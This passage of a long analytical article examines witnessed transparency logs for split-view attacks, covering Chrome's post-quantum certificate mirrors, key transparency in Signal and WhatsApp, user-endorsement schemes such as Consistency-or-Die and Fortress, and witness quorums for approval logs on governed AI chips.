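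The short lifetimes also reduce how long evidence must be kept. Chrome's plan allows certificates of up to 47 days, although Ristić reads its draft policy as limiting an authority's main cosigner to seven days and leaving longer certificates to optional extra cosigners. Clements says that log entries must stay available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires, so a log could discard the entry for a seven-day certificate three weeks after issue. A victim who became suspicious two months after an attack might find the entry gone from the logs and would then need someone to have archived it.

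No browser has yet tested third-party witnessing, which is meant to prevent split views. In the first experiment, which Chrome ran with Cloudflare, Cloudflare stood in for a certificate authority and used ordinary signatures. According to 2025 slides on Transparency.dev, the trial covered only signatureless certificates, "thus no 3p [third-party] witnessing or mirroring". *First External Operators Apply to Chrome's Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that about 1,000 sites took part and that each connection had a conventional certificate as a fallback.

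### A reason to run a mirror

DeBlasio concedes that it has been hard for years to find enough capacity for Certificate Transparency, because operators get little in return for running a log. The new programme rewards certificate authorities by having Chrome accept their certificates. In return, Chrome will expect them, at least at first, to run mirrors that all other authorities can use, which means watching their competitors' logs.

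In its February 2026 post on the new certificates, Google (2026) proposed that would-be authorities first run a mirror or monitor the checks that authorities make on domain owners, so that they could be admitted on the strength of their record. A company that hopes to sell certificates could therefore have a reason to pay for a mirror.

Neither reward applies to ordinary witnesses like those Sigsum uses. Software publishers have no equivalent of Chrome's list of accepted authorities, and the age project can't make anybody's business depend on cosigning its releases. Some of the code and experience might carry over, since TrustFabric is building software for both mirrors and witnesses. An organisation that already staffs a mirror day and night could add a plain witness at little extra cost if asked.

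Chrome's targets are strict enough to keep casual volunteers out. A mirror in the test programme should be up for 99 per cent of any 30-day period, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime. Its daily uptime shouldn't fall below 99.9 per cent, or about 86 seconds of downtime a day, for more than three days in a row. It must also store and serve every entry from the logs it mirrors. DeBlasio says other interested parties are welcome to run mirrors, but running one is a far bigger commitment than keeping a paperback-sized device plugged in at home.

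### Whether large firms will dominate

Large firms have written most of the rules. Engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys wrote the draft standard, and Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* says Google is doing most of the work. Google also decides which authorities and mirrors Chrome recognises, monitors them, and supplies free software for both.

Cloudflare is taking on several roles too. It announced in *Building a certificate authority for the whole Internet* (2026) that it was applying to become a certificate authority. The same day, it said in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) that the authority would support the new certificates at scale. Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that the company plans to start issuing them in the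 first quarter of 2027. By the end of September, Cloudflare had applied to the programmes through which Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla choose the authorities they trust, and was waiting for answers from all four.

Cloudflare argues that the web relies on a few dominant certificate authorities, so a failure at one would spread widely. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates*, adds that the company wants a second large source of free certificates in case Let's Encrypt gets into trouble. Another big issuer helps against outages but less against coercion, because Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt are both American. Having Cloudflare issue certificates adds little risk for sites that already use it, since their visitors' connections usually end at Cloudflare's servers, where the company could read the traffic without forging a certificate.

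Smaller and foreign operators can still join. Chrome's second phase, due in the first quarter of 2027, is for organisations that had a working Certificate Transparency log in Chrome before February 2026. IPng Networks, which names three people as operators of its logs, had those logs on the Chrome and Safari lists by October 2025. Geomys and TrustAsia, a certificate authority in Shanghai, applied to join the test programme in July 2026. Ivezic calls TrustAsia's application a test of whether Chrome can attract operators from different parts of the world, and notes that Google still decides whom to admit. Newsroom America reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is putting more than €1 million into the work of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, on the new certificates through 2027.

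Governments have tried to influence such lists before. According to Rijo, a 2021 draft of the European Union's eIDAS rules would have forced browsers to trust authorities that member states approved. Ten organisations, including Mozilla and Cloudflare, warned in 2023 that this would probably weaken security. Browser makers' control of admission keeps out authorities that a government might impose, but it leaves the decision with a few American companies.

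A more varied list of mirrors wouldn't automatically make users safer, because the authority picks which mirror cosigns each certificate. If Chrome recognises 20 mirrors in ten countries and requires one cosignature, a dishonest authority needs only one of the 20 to cooperate, and each mirror added to the list gives it another to try. Variety would protect users if the browser required cosignatures from mirrors in different countries, much as Syta and colleagues suggested. The Chrome rule, as DeBlasio outlines it, requires a different operator but doesn't specify where that operator must be based.

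## Auditors and user witnesses in messaging apps, 2020 to 2026

A messaging company is well placed to mount a split-view attack, because it keeps the list of users' keys and also carries their messages.

In apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, each user has a secret key that stays on the phone and a public key that other people use to encrypt messages to that user. The company's server hands out the public keys. Suppose Bob wants to write to Alice, but the server gives him an eavesdropper's key instead of hers. Bob's phone encrypts the message with that key, so the eavesdropper can decrypt it, read or change it, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Signal's account of its defence, Yen (2026) thinks this would take a privileged insider or somebody who had got past the security of a major cloud provider. A government that can give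 the company orders could also do it.

Users could always check their keys by hand. Signal shows each pair of users a "safety number" to compare in person or through another channel. Almost nobody did this, according to *Automatic key verification* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a key directory log adds

Key transparency means keeping the directory of users' public keys in a transparency log. The server adds an entry whenever a user registers or changes keys. Alice's phone regularly checks that the entries for her contain only her own keys, and Bob's phone looks her up when it needs her key. If the server lists a false key for Alice, her phone should find it.

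This works only if a phone can find one person's entries without downloading the whole log, so Signal's server publishes a new index of users each time it adds an entry. Yen describes a simplified search in which Alice has a single entry. Bob's phone asks for the index from the middle of the log. If Alice is in it, her entry is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. Repeating this finds her entry in a log of a billion after about 30 steps. Alice's phone follows the same path, so it checks the entries that Bob's phone relied on.

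The server could also add a false key, let Bob use it, and restore the real one before Alice's next check. Bob therefore has to look Alice up again later. Signal's app checks a user's own entries automatically, but Bob has to open the safety number screen and tap a button to check Alice's.

A split view defeats all of these checks. The server gives Bob a log with the false key and gives Alice one without it, so both phones find what they expect. *Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023), a directory design partly by engineers at Meta, treats agreement on the log's state as a separate component, which needs a channel outside the server.

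Alice and Bob can't rule out a split view by sending each other checkpoints through the app, because the server can replace a checkpoint on the way. Signing the checkpoints doesn't help, because to verify the signatures each would need the other's genuine public key, which is what they were trying to check.

### Signal's three auditors

Signal launched automatic key verification on August 11, 2026, with Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits as outside auditors. They do more than Sigsum's witnesses because they also process every entry. According to Yen, an auditor checks that each new index differs from the previous one by a single entry and that the server hasn't altered any earlier part of the log. It then signs that state of the log and never signs a different version of it.

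Signal scrambles phone numbers, usernames and keys before auditors receive them to protect users' privacy, so an auditor can't tell whether a key belongs to Alice. An auditor would sign a log containing a false key as long as the server had added it in the proper way, and only Alice's phone can detect that the key is false.

Trail of Bits (2026) reports that Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, one of which Signal runs itself. Signal's own signature may help if an attacker breaks into only the directory server, but it gives no protection against a dishonest Signal, which would still need both outside auditors to sign two histories. Trail of Bits, which does its auditing unpaid, wrote its auditing program from scratch, so a bug in Signal's version needn't affect it.

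The auditors may run up to seven days behind the log. The app accepts a new checkpoint if it extends one that all three auditors have endorsed within that time. A malicious server can therefore fork the log from the last endorsed checkpoint, keep Bob on the fork for up to a week, and read his messages during that time. After that, his app will raise a warning because honest auditors will not have endorsed his version of the log.

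The warning is the weakest part of the design. The app reports that verification has failed but doesn't stop Bob from sending messages. According to Trail of Bits, it uses the same wording, that the feature is "currently unavailable for your device", both when it can't verify the log and when it finds an unexpected key in the user's own entry. Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists innocent reasons the feature may be unavailable, including a wrong clock and a contact's new phone number, and says that a missing status doesn't indicate a compromised chat. It recommends comparing safety numbers instead, which is sound advice, but few people have ever compared them.

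If an auditor shut down without a replacement, everyone who uses the feature would see the same warning about a week later. It would look the same to users if the auditor refused to sign because it had detected a fork. Neither Yen nor Trail of Bits describes a public alarm for that case, though the auditor could publish what it had seen.

Automatic verification also works only if the app has the contact's phone number. People who connect by username, often because they want to keep their number private, have to compare safety numbers by hand.

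### WhatsApp's auditor

Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's directory since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe two separate jobs, one of which guards against a split view. For that job, WhatsApp regularly sends Cloudflare a new state of the directory, identified by a number, the previous root hash and the new root hash. Cloudflare checks that the numbers are consecutive and that it hasn't already seen a different root for the same number, then signs the state together with the time.

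Checking that WhatsApp changed the directory only in permitted ways takes much more computation, so Cloudflare does it afterwards. A fresh signature therefore means that Cloudflare has seen one version of this state but has not yet checked its contents. Anybody can download WhatsApp's proofs and repeat the check.

It is less clear what WhatsApp's users would notice if Cloudflare stopped signing. Meunier and Galicer direct people who want to check the signatures to a website and a command-line program. Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* says that a log can pass the signatures on to its users, which leaves the decision to the log's operator. If the app accepted a directory without Cloudflare's signature, WhatsApp could show one victim a fork that Cloudflare never saw.

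### The options in the draft standard

The IETF is writing a standard for key transparency. McMillion (2026), in *Key Transparency Architecture*, the June version of its overview, allows three ways to run a log:

| Arrangement | What the outside party does | What protects users from a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Checks the log and signs its state | The operator and the auditor don't collude |
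| Third-party management | Stores and runs the log, while the operator approves changes | The operator and the manager don't collude |
| Contact monitoring | There is no outside party | Phones compare checkpoints anonymously or with one another |

For an anonymous comparison, the phone requests the current checkpoint without revealing whose phone it is, and compares it with the one it received under its own account. A server that shows users different versions has to guess which one to send. If it had split its users into two equal halves and guessed at random, ten checks would have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing it. A server that showed a different version only to Bob would probably send the public version, and Bob's phone would detect the mismatch at once. However, the server could refuse anonymous requests or claim a fault.

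Phones can also compare checkpoints directly, for example by scanning a code. McMillion warns that this is secure only if the users who do so form one connected network. If they form separate groups, the server can show each group a different history.

When a log has several auditors, the draft requires signatures from at least a majority. That minimum is low because, as with witnesses, a two-of-three rule fails if one auditor is corrupt. Signal is stricter and requires all three to sign.

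The draft's recommendation that apps give users a way to check on the auditors has also weakened. In the February version, McMillion wrote that apps with an outside party "SHOULD" let users turn on contact monitoring for themselves, but the June version uses "MAY".

Contact monitoring exists partly because auditors are hard to find. Transparency.dev's *Key Transparency / When Collusion-Based Security Fails*, the summary of a talk by the draft's author, calls finding an independent and trustworthy third party "often an overwhelming hurdle". Signal and WhatsApp both managed it with Cloudflare's help, but an obscure app might not. *Weak Consistency mode in Key Transparency*, by the Microsoft researchers Ghosh and Chase, offers a mode without auditors that gives slightly weaker security.

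### Drawing endorsers by lot

Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, in *Consistency-or-Die* (2024), object that even 10 to 50 auditors are too few for an app with a billion users, because a powerful attacker could corrupt them all. They have randomly chosen users endorse the log's state instead. Each round has four phases:

1. The server collects new and changed keys.
2. It signs the new state of the directory and sends it to every active phone.
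3. Each phone combines its secret key with a random number that all phones share. The result works like a lottery ticket that the phone can't influence but can prove it drew. A phone with a winning ticket signs the state it received and sends the signature and proof to the server.
4. Every phone downloads the endorsements. It accepts the state only if enough winners signed exactly what it received, and otherwise stops taking part for good.

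The attacker can't hack or bribe the winners beforehand because it doesn't know who they are until they have signed. To protect them afterwards, each phone replaces its signing key and erases the old one before sending its endorsement.

As with the witness quorum, this works only if fewer than a third of the active phones are corrupt. The required number of endorsements must be more than either side of a fork could collect from half the honest phones and all the corrupt ones, but no more than the honest phones alone can supply.

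Brorsson and colleagues work this out for a billion users, of whom 60 per cent are honest, 20 per cent corrupt and 20 per cent offline. If each phone has a one in 100,000 chance of winning, an honest server can expect about 6,000 endorsements and each side of a fork about 5,000. The actual numbers vary by chance, so they choose the odds and the threshold together to make both kinds of failure extremely rare. For a failure chance of about 2^-80, each phone has to see 12,584 endorsements. If only 1 per cent of users are corrupt, 944 endorsements are enough.

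On an iPhone 12, checking one endorsement took about two milliseconds, so checking 12,584 would take about 25 seconds. Brorsson and colleagues consider this practical because it fits within a one-minute round. But checking that many every minute would keep a processor core busy about 40 per cent of the time, and the signatures alone, at 64 bytes each, would total more than a gigabyte a day. Daily rounds would need very little processing or data, but a new key might then wait a day for endorsement.

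The published protocol also has a small flaw that looks easy to fix. The server checks that an endorser won the lottery but not that the signature is valid, and phones stop if any winner's signature fails. One malicious winner could therefore stop every phone that received an invalid signature, unless the server filtered it out.

Fake users are a harder problem. The security argument assumes that each person has one registered key, but in a messaging app the suspect server keeps the register. With 600 million honest phones active, the server would need to invent 300 million more to fork the log. Brorsson and colleagues suggest making the list of users public to increase confidence that most are real, which would also reveal who uses the app. *Fortress* objects that the scheme still depends on a third party, a trusted identity provider, to keep out fake participants. The same objection would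 apply to AI chips that countersigned for one another if the suspect party could issue their identities.

### Asking the user's own contacts

*Fortress*, published in October 2026, proposes using people who already know each other as witnesses. Ghosh and Chase wrote it with Anastasiia Kucherenko of HES-SO Valais-Wallis, a Swiss university. Its users start with their contacts' genuine keys. In every round, each phone signs the directory state it received and sends the signed state to its contacts through the server. If the server has shown two contacts different states, they receive two conflicting statements signed by the server, which anyone can verify as proof of misbehaviour.

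The difficulty is that people lose phones and reinstall apps. *Fortress* calls this a reset, and assumes that the user may lose every key. Suppose Alice resets and her only connection to other people is the server. The server gives her contacts a false key for her, and gives her new phone false keys for all of them. It can then sign messages to Alice as her contact Bob, and to Bob as Alice. Everything on her phone looks as it would if the keys were genuine, so no calculation can reveal the attack. Soon after each reset, Alice therefore needs to communicate with somebody at least once without going through the server. Until she does, she can't know whether the server has cut her off.

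This argument also exposes a gap in Consistency-or-Die. A new phone has no record of the real directory, so the server could show it a fake one filled with invented users, whose endorsements the server can produce because it holds their keys. The argument is less of a problem for auditors, because a phone with a genuine copy of the app gets their public keys from the app rather than from the messaging server.

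*Fortress* requires a majority of Alice's contacts to vouch for her new key. If Bob's word were enough, Alice would need only one meeting, but a server with Bob's stolen key could vouch for a false Alice, then use the false Alice's key to vouch for a false Carol, and so on without limit. If Alice has ten contacts, Carol's phone accepts the new key only after at least six of them have signed a directory state that contains it. Those six must be contacts whose keys Carol's phone already trusts and who haven't reset recently. Carol may not know Alice's other contacts, so each phone also stores the keys of its contacts' contacts.

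The server might avoid delivering a signature that would expose the attack by claiming that its sender had also reset. If too many of Carol's contacts seem to have reset at once, her phone prompts her to check with some of them directly. The server might also give everyone, including Alice, the same false key for Alice. That leaves no conflicting signatures to publish, but Alice's phone recognises the false key, and she has to reach all her contacts without using the server to correct it.

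*Fortress* proves that within four rounds, either all users hold the same state or somebody has proof that the server cheated. The proof makes several assumptions:

- All phones are online in every round, and the rounds are perfectly synchronised.
- Everyone has the same number of contacts, and nobody ever adds or drops one.
- An attacker has stolen the keys of at most one user in any neighbourhood of contacts and their contacts.
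- Nobody resets twice within five rounds, and nobody can intercept or fake the meetings outside the server.

Even a flat phone battery breaks the assumption about being online. The phone's contacts would not receive an expected message and would have to contact its owner directly, so everyday interruptions would cause constant false alarms. *Fortress* calls itself a feasibility result and suggests that later versions could wait for enough confirmations instead of a fixed number of rounds.

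Message volume is another obstacle. *Fortress* estimates its overhead for 300 contacts per user and one-minute rounds. Each phone would then receive signed messages from up to 90,000 contacts of contacts every minute, though fewer if contact lists overlap. At the speed Brorsson and colleagues measured, checking 90,000 signatures would take about 50 seconds of every minute. The server would also need every user's contact list to route the messages.

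According to *Fortress*, each reset requires about one outside meeting. A second is needed if another contact has reset in the last three rounds. If each of the 300 contacts resets once a month, a second meeting would be needed in about 2 per cent of resets.

### Choosing between auditors and users

Auditors require little work from the phone, which has only a few signatures to check, and they are identifiable. If Cloudflare's key signed two versions of a directory, the signatures would be evidence against a company with a reputation to lose. A phone that endorsed two versions would leave similar evidence, but its owner might be a victim of malware or might not exist.

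The auditors are vulnerable because there are so few of them. Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits are all American, so one government could order all three to cooperate and keep quiet. That is harder than ordering Signal alone, since any of the three might go to court or leak the order, but far easier than corrupting a third of a billion phones.

Auditors are the better choice for now, mainly because they can protect a phone right after a reset, when the schemes that rely on users are weakest. Users would be more useful as a check on the auditors. Phones could compare checkpoints whenever their owners met, without the constant traffic that Fortress needs. A single match with someone on the public history would show that the server and its auditors hadn't put that phone on a fork.

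Neither approach helps if the company sends one user a malicious version of the app, which could skip every check. Defending against that attack requires a log of the software, like Sigsum's. With a genuine app, a person whose government might compel the auditors can still compare safety numbers in person, without trusting the auditors or the directory.

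## Whether AI hardware approval logs could find enough witnesses

Signal's three auditors are all American, which may be enough for a messaging app but would not be for a log that both the United States and China had to trust. Several researchers have proposed AI chips that run only what a recognised authority has approved. If rival states agreed on what such chips may do, each would want to know that the others weren't secretly approving something else.

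### Chips that wait for approval

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious version. GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models, would refuse any program without a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Such a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, and the paper cites a proof checker only 300 lines long. Nobody would have to approve individual programs, but somebody would still have to approve the specification. The paper leaves that to higher-level rules called provable meta-contracts, which could, for example, define a vote.

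*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes some simpler controls as easy early targets, including AI hardware that works only in certain places, stops after a set time, or can be switched off remotely. One of its examples is a computing centre that obeys legal limits on computing and keeps unauthorised programs off its machines.

The most developed engineering is in three 2025 reports that ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes a small guarantee processor that sits beside each AI chip, watches its work and blocks whatever breaks the current rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. In Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the device installs a rule update only if the update has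 valid signatures from k of the n listed parties. An update can also change the list of signers. To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the chip could need a periodic licence that names the oldest version still allowed.

Petrie and Aarne's update procedure relies on signatures alone, with no public log and no witnesses. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise have the hardware check signatures and proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe a computing centre with secured hardware but no log. Petrie and Aarne do note that it would be useful to show which updates an approver has and hasn't signed, and that proving the absence of a signature would probably take evidence from every device that holds the approver's key. A transparency log would be simpler. If chips reject any approval that isn't in the log, a secret signature has no effect, and an approver under suspicion can point to the log.

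### The hardware in December 2026

No chip on the market works this way. The closest existing feature is secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware (its low-level built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers might extend this so that existing chips need an occasional licence to keep working. They also note that attackers can defeat secure boot on unprotected devices by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks the signature.

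*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, reports that there is no prototype of a licence that several governments must approve. It leaves open who the signatories should be and what should happen when one doesn't respond. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, even with a manufacturer's help, chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started now, this would happen between 2030 and 2034.

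American lawmakers are working on the narrower question of where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to reveal that they have been diverted. The options include inspections, company statements, and ping checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a ping check, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

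Congress may add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act this month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills on December 3. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) says the version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and gives it a year. That version falls well short of requiring approvals. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

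Nvidia has started a GPU tracking system that it alone monitors. On November 30 it told newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). An approval log can't control those chips, because they don't need approval.

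Researchers disagree about what is holding back stronger controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats adoption as a bigger obstacle than technology, and argues that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to several national ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes severe, unsolved security problems in the hardware, and warns that a flaw could require replacing millions of chips. The security problem matters more for a log, because a state that can open the enclosure and alter the chip does not need to show it a false history.

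### A secret approval

Suppose the hardware works as intended and five states agree on rules for large AI training runs. A joint authority signs each approved ruleset or workload, an approval log records it, and every chip requires proof that an approval is in the log.

The authority's office is in State A. State A forces the authority to approve a forbidden training run and orders the log's operator to add that approval to a second history. It then delivers the approval, the inclusion proof and the matching checkpoint to the chips in one of its data centres. The other four states read a log that doesn't contain the approval.

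The chips' owner is an accomplice in this attack, whereas a browser's owner would be the victim. The victims here are the states reading the clean log. The conflicting checkpoints sit on machines in a guarded building, and nobody there will send them out. Gossip can't help much, so the chips themselves have to require cosignatures before they accept an approval.

Witnesses force State A to put the approval for the forbidden run in the public history, but they don't stop the run, just as they don't stop a malicious software update. The other states will see the approval, possibly before the run has got very far, and can respond.

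A log also adds little where chips accept only approvals signed by every state, since no approval can then be issued without a state's knowledge. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from this arrangement, with major states as "approvers" whose keys are put into the guarantee processor at assembly. Each ruleset expires, perhaps after three months, to make owners install the newest one. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset in time, every chip locks down. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, perhaps only one, extend the current rules.

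That exception reopens the door to secrecy. In their example, all approvers sign a stricter ruleset, and then one of them quietly extends the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there "would have no way of knowing" that stricter rules exist. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

- More approvers must sign an extension. With only three approvers, though, requiring two lets any two of them hold the system hostage.
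- Chips report which rules they are running. A state can answer that some of its chips were lost in transit and can't report.
- Each approver's key sits in a device that numbers everything it signs and can't sign two conflicting orders. They leave the details to further research.

A witnessed log would do the job of that last device without anyone having to trust it. The log would hold only rulesets and extensions, and a chip would accept a ruleset only if it is the log's last entry, under a checkpoint that a quorum has cosigned in the past 30 days. Once the stricter rules are in the log, honest witnesses won't cosign the shorter list that ended with the old ones, so the old rules stop working within 30 days. Everybody could also read any extension, since it would be an entry in the log. However, chips would then depend on the witnesses every month.

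### Counting witnesses by state

A state may be able to direct every witness in its territory and forbid them to talk about it, as the British notice to Apple showed. Aarne and Petrie expect a similar problem in votes on rules, where a state with several representatives would have reason to make them vote as a bloc. The quorum rule should therefore assume that all the witnesses in one state could be dishonest together.

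A log could have 15 witnesses, three in each of five states, and a quorum of 10. If one state corrupts its three witnesses, 12 honest ones remain. The log could try to create a split view by showing one history to six of them and a different history to the other six. The three corrupt witnesses would sign both, but each history would have only nine signatures, one short of the quorum. An uneven division could get one history to 10 signatures, but the other would then have at most eight. The state can't block the log either, because the 12 honest witnesses can meet the quorum on their own.

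Two states acting together control six of the 15 witnesses. The log shows one history to four of the honest witnesses and a different one to the other five. With the six corrupt signatures added, the histories have 10 and 11 signatures, so chips will accept both. The two states could instead stop the log by withholding their signatures, because the nine honest witnesses are one short of the 10 that chips require.

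The nine honest witnesses come from three states, however, so the log can divide them into four and five only by showing different histories to witnesses in the same state. If each state's three witnesses compared checkpoints before signing, the log could at best divide them into three and six, and one history would get only nine signatures.

Chips can get the same protection by counting in two steps. A state counts once two of its three witnesses have signed, and a chip requires four states out of five. An honest state can support only one history, because any two pairs of its three witnesses share a member. Two histories would need eight state endorsements in total, but with two corrupt states there can be at most seven. A policy file with groups of witnesses, like Sigsum's, could express this rule.

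| What chips demand | States needed to split the log | States needed to block it | Chance of a quorum if one state withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 9 of 15 | 1 | 3 | over 99.99% |
| Any 10 of 15 | 2 | 2 | 99.98% |
| Any 11 of 15 | 3 | 2 | 99.4% |
| Any 12 of 15 | 3 | 2 | 88.6% |
| Any 13 of 15 | 4 | 1 | none |
| Two witnesses from each of 4 states | 3 | 2 | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that each remaining witness is online 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The two-step rule is about as reliable as a quorum of 10, and splitting the log under it takes one more state.

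If one state controls a third or more of the witnesses, it can either split the log or block it, whatever the quorum. With five of 15 witnesses, for example, it can split the log at any quorum up to 10 and block it at any quorum of 11 or more.

The same arithmetic applies to alliances. If the witnesses belong to three blocs, at least one bloc must have at least a third of them, so a list that is safe from both splitting and blocking needs witnesses from at least four independent blocs. If every state followed either the United States or China, no list of witnesses could be safe from both attacks, however long it was.

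### Who could serve

A good witness cannot be directed by anyone else on the list, has a reason to do the job honestly, and will exist until the chips wear out.

| Candidate | Who can direct it | Why it would take part | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security institutes | Their governments | Close to their existing work | Depends on the government of the day |
| Rival governments | Nobody else on the list | To catch the others cheating | Strong |
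| Chipmakers | Their home governments | To keep selling chips | Strong |
| Universities | Their home governments, to varying degrees | Research and prestige | Strong for the university, weak for a project |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Home governments, and donors to a degree | Reputation | Depends on donations |
| Today's witness operators | Their home governments | Their own logs and customers | A few years promised at most |
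| A new international body | Its member states | It would be its purpose | Strong once it exists |

AI security institutes are government offices that test advanced AI models. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. Both survived a change of government, though their priorities changed. An institute can't be independent of its own state, but it doesn't have to be if a witness list openly identifies it as that state's witness. However, too few institutes belong to states that aren't closely aligned. The institutes' international network had ten founding members in 2024, most of them American allies, and China wasn't among them.

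Chipmakers make poor witnesses even though they have the staff and the money. Whoever writes a chip's firmware can change the list of witnesses inside it, so a chipmaker's cosignature gives no protection against the chipmaker itself. Its interests may also conflict with the log's purpose. Newsroom America reports that Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was feasible, while a trade association Nvidia belongs to was publicly calling it "potentially infeasible".

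METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do autonomously, would have good reason to take part honestly, because a dishonest signature would destroy the reputation it depends on. It is as exposed to court orders as any other American organisation. The three organisations that run witnesses for software logs today have practical experience, but none offers the guaranteed service that a chip's owner would want. They might be more useful as contractors who run the machines for other witnesses.

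An international body could run a witness that belongs to no state. Austria's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency protects the agency's premises in Vienna from Austrian police and courts, and a witness with similar protection wouldn't count as belonging to its host country. The body's member states could still control the witness together, and creating the body would take a treaty or something close to one. Aarne and Petrie expect that such a body would be needed anyway to oversee the factories that make the chips.

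Filling 15 places isn't hard, since the United States, China, India, Switzerland and a member of the European Union could each name an institute, a university and a private operator. The list's safety depends on whether any two of the five countries' witnesses would act together. If the American and European witnesses did, the two-step rule would prevent a split view, but they could still stop the log.

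### Root keys and nuclear tests

States and organisations have shared custody of sensitive systems before. The closest technical precedent is the key at the top of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects the internet's directory of site names. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the directory, has used the key in public ceremonies since 2010, normally four times a year. Twenty-one volunteers from around the world hold credentials. Seven are assigned to each of the two vaults, and three of those seven must attend to unlock the signing device. The other seven hold shares of a backup, and five shares would be enough to restore it.

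The ceremonies show that people from many countries will keep turning up for years to do a dull but important job, but they don't rule out one government taking control. Both vaults are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California, and ICANN is a Californian corporation. If witnesses are counted by which government could control them, the 21 volunteers count as one witness.

Nuclear test monitoring is much more widely spread. The network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is planned to have 337 facilities in 89 countries, and most are already working. They detect shock waves, sample the air for radioactive particles, and send their data to a centre in Vienna that shares it with all the treaty's signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, even though the treaty has never come into force and neither the United States nor China has ratified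 it. Rivals can evidently build a shared system for monitoring one another before they fully agree on the rules.

The network has also had a host stop cooperating. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that might have picked up radioactive traces stopped sending data. The other stations kept working, and the missing data drew suspicion. A witness whose signature the chips require would have far more power than those stations if it went silent, because it could bring computing to a halt.

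### Why rivals might agree

Witnesses would have little work to do. Rulesets might change a few times a year. Even if the log also recorded 1,000 approvals of large training runs a year, a witness would get one new checkpoint about every nine hours. Training runs last weeks or months, so an operator could wait an hour for a slow witness. The log would record far more approvals if every program needed its own, but Tegmark and Omohundro's design avoids that by having chips check proofs against one approved specification.

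Rival governments also have a strong reason to run a witness, unlike the operators of software witnesses. Aarne and Petrie expect these governments' intelligence agencies to look for violations anyway, and running a witness would give a government a signed copy of every state of the log.

Whether rivals would join depends on what they could gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model with two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning an AI race is worth U, losing is worth nothing, and a race ends in catastrophe for both with probability p. If the first state to cheat wins the race with probability w, cheating is the better choice only when U(1 − p)w is more than 1. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, that requires w to be above 74 per cent.

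A witnessed log lowers w, because a state that can't approve forbidden work in secret gets less of a head start. But the result depends heavily on guessed values. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56 per cent chance of winning would make cheating worthwhile. Losing the race is also no better than catastrophe in the model, which makes racing look less attractive than some governments may think it is.

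A small pilot might be easier to agree on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that even prototype quantities of chips that several states could verify would be useful, for instance to evaluate AI models in a way they all trust. Four or five witnesses could serve such a pilot without putting anyone's economy at risk.

### A foreign veto

Governments may never accept that foreigners can switch off computers on their soil. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain back doors, following American calls for location checks. The Chip Security Act disclaims kill switches even though Americans would control them.

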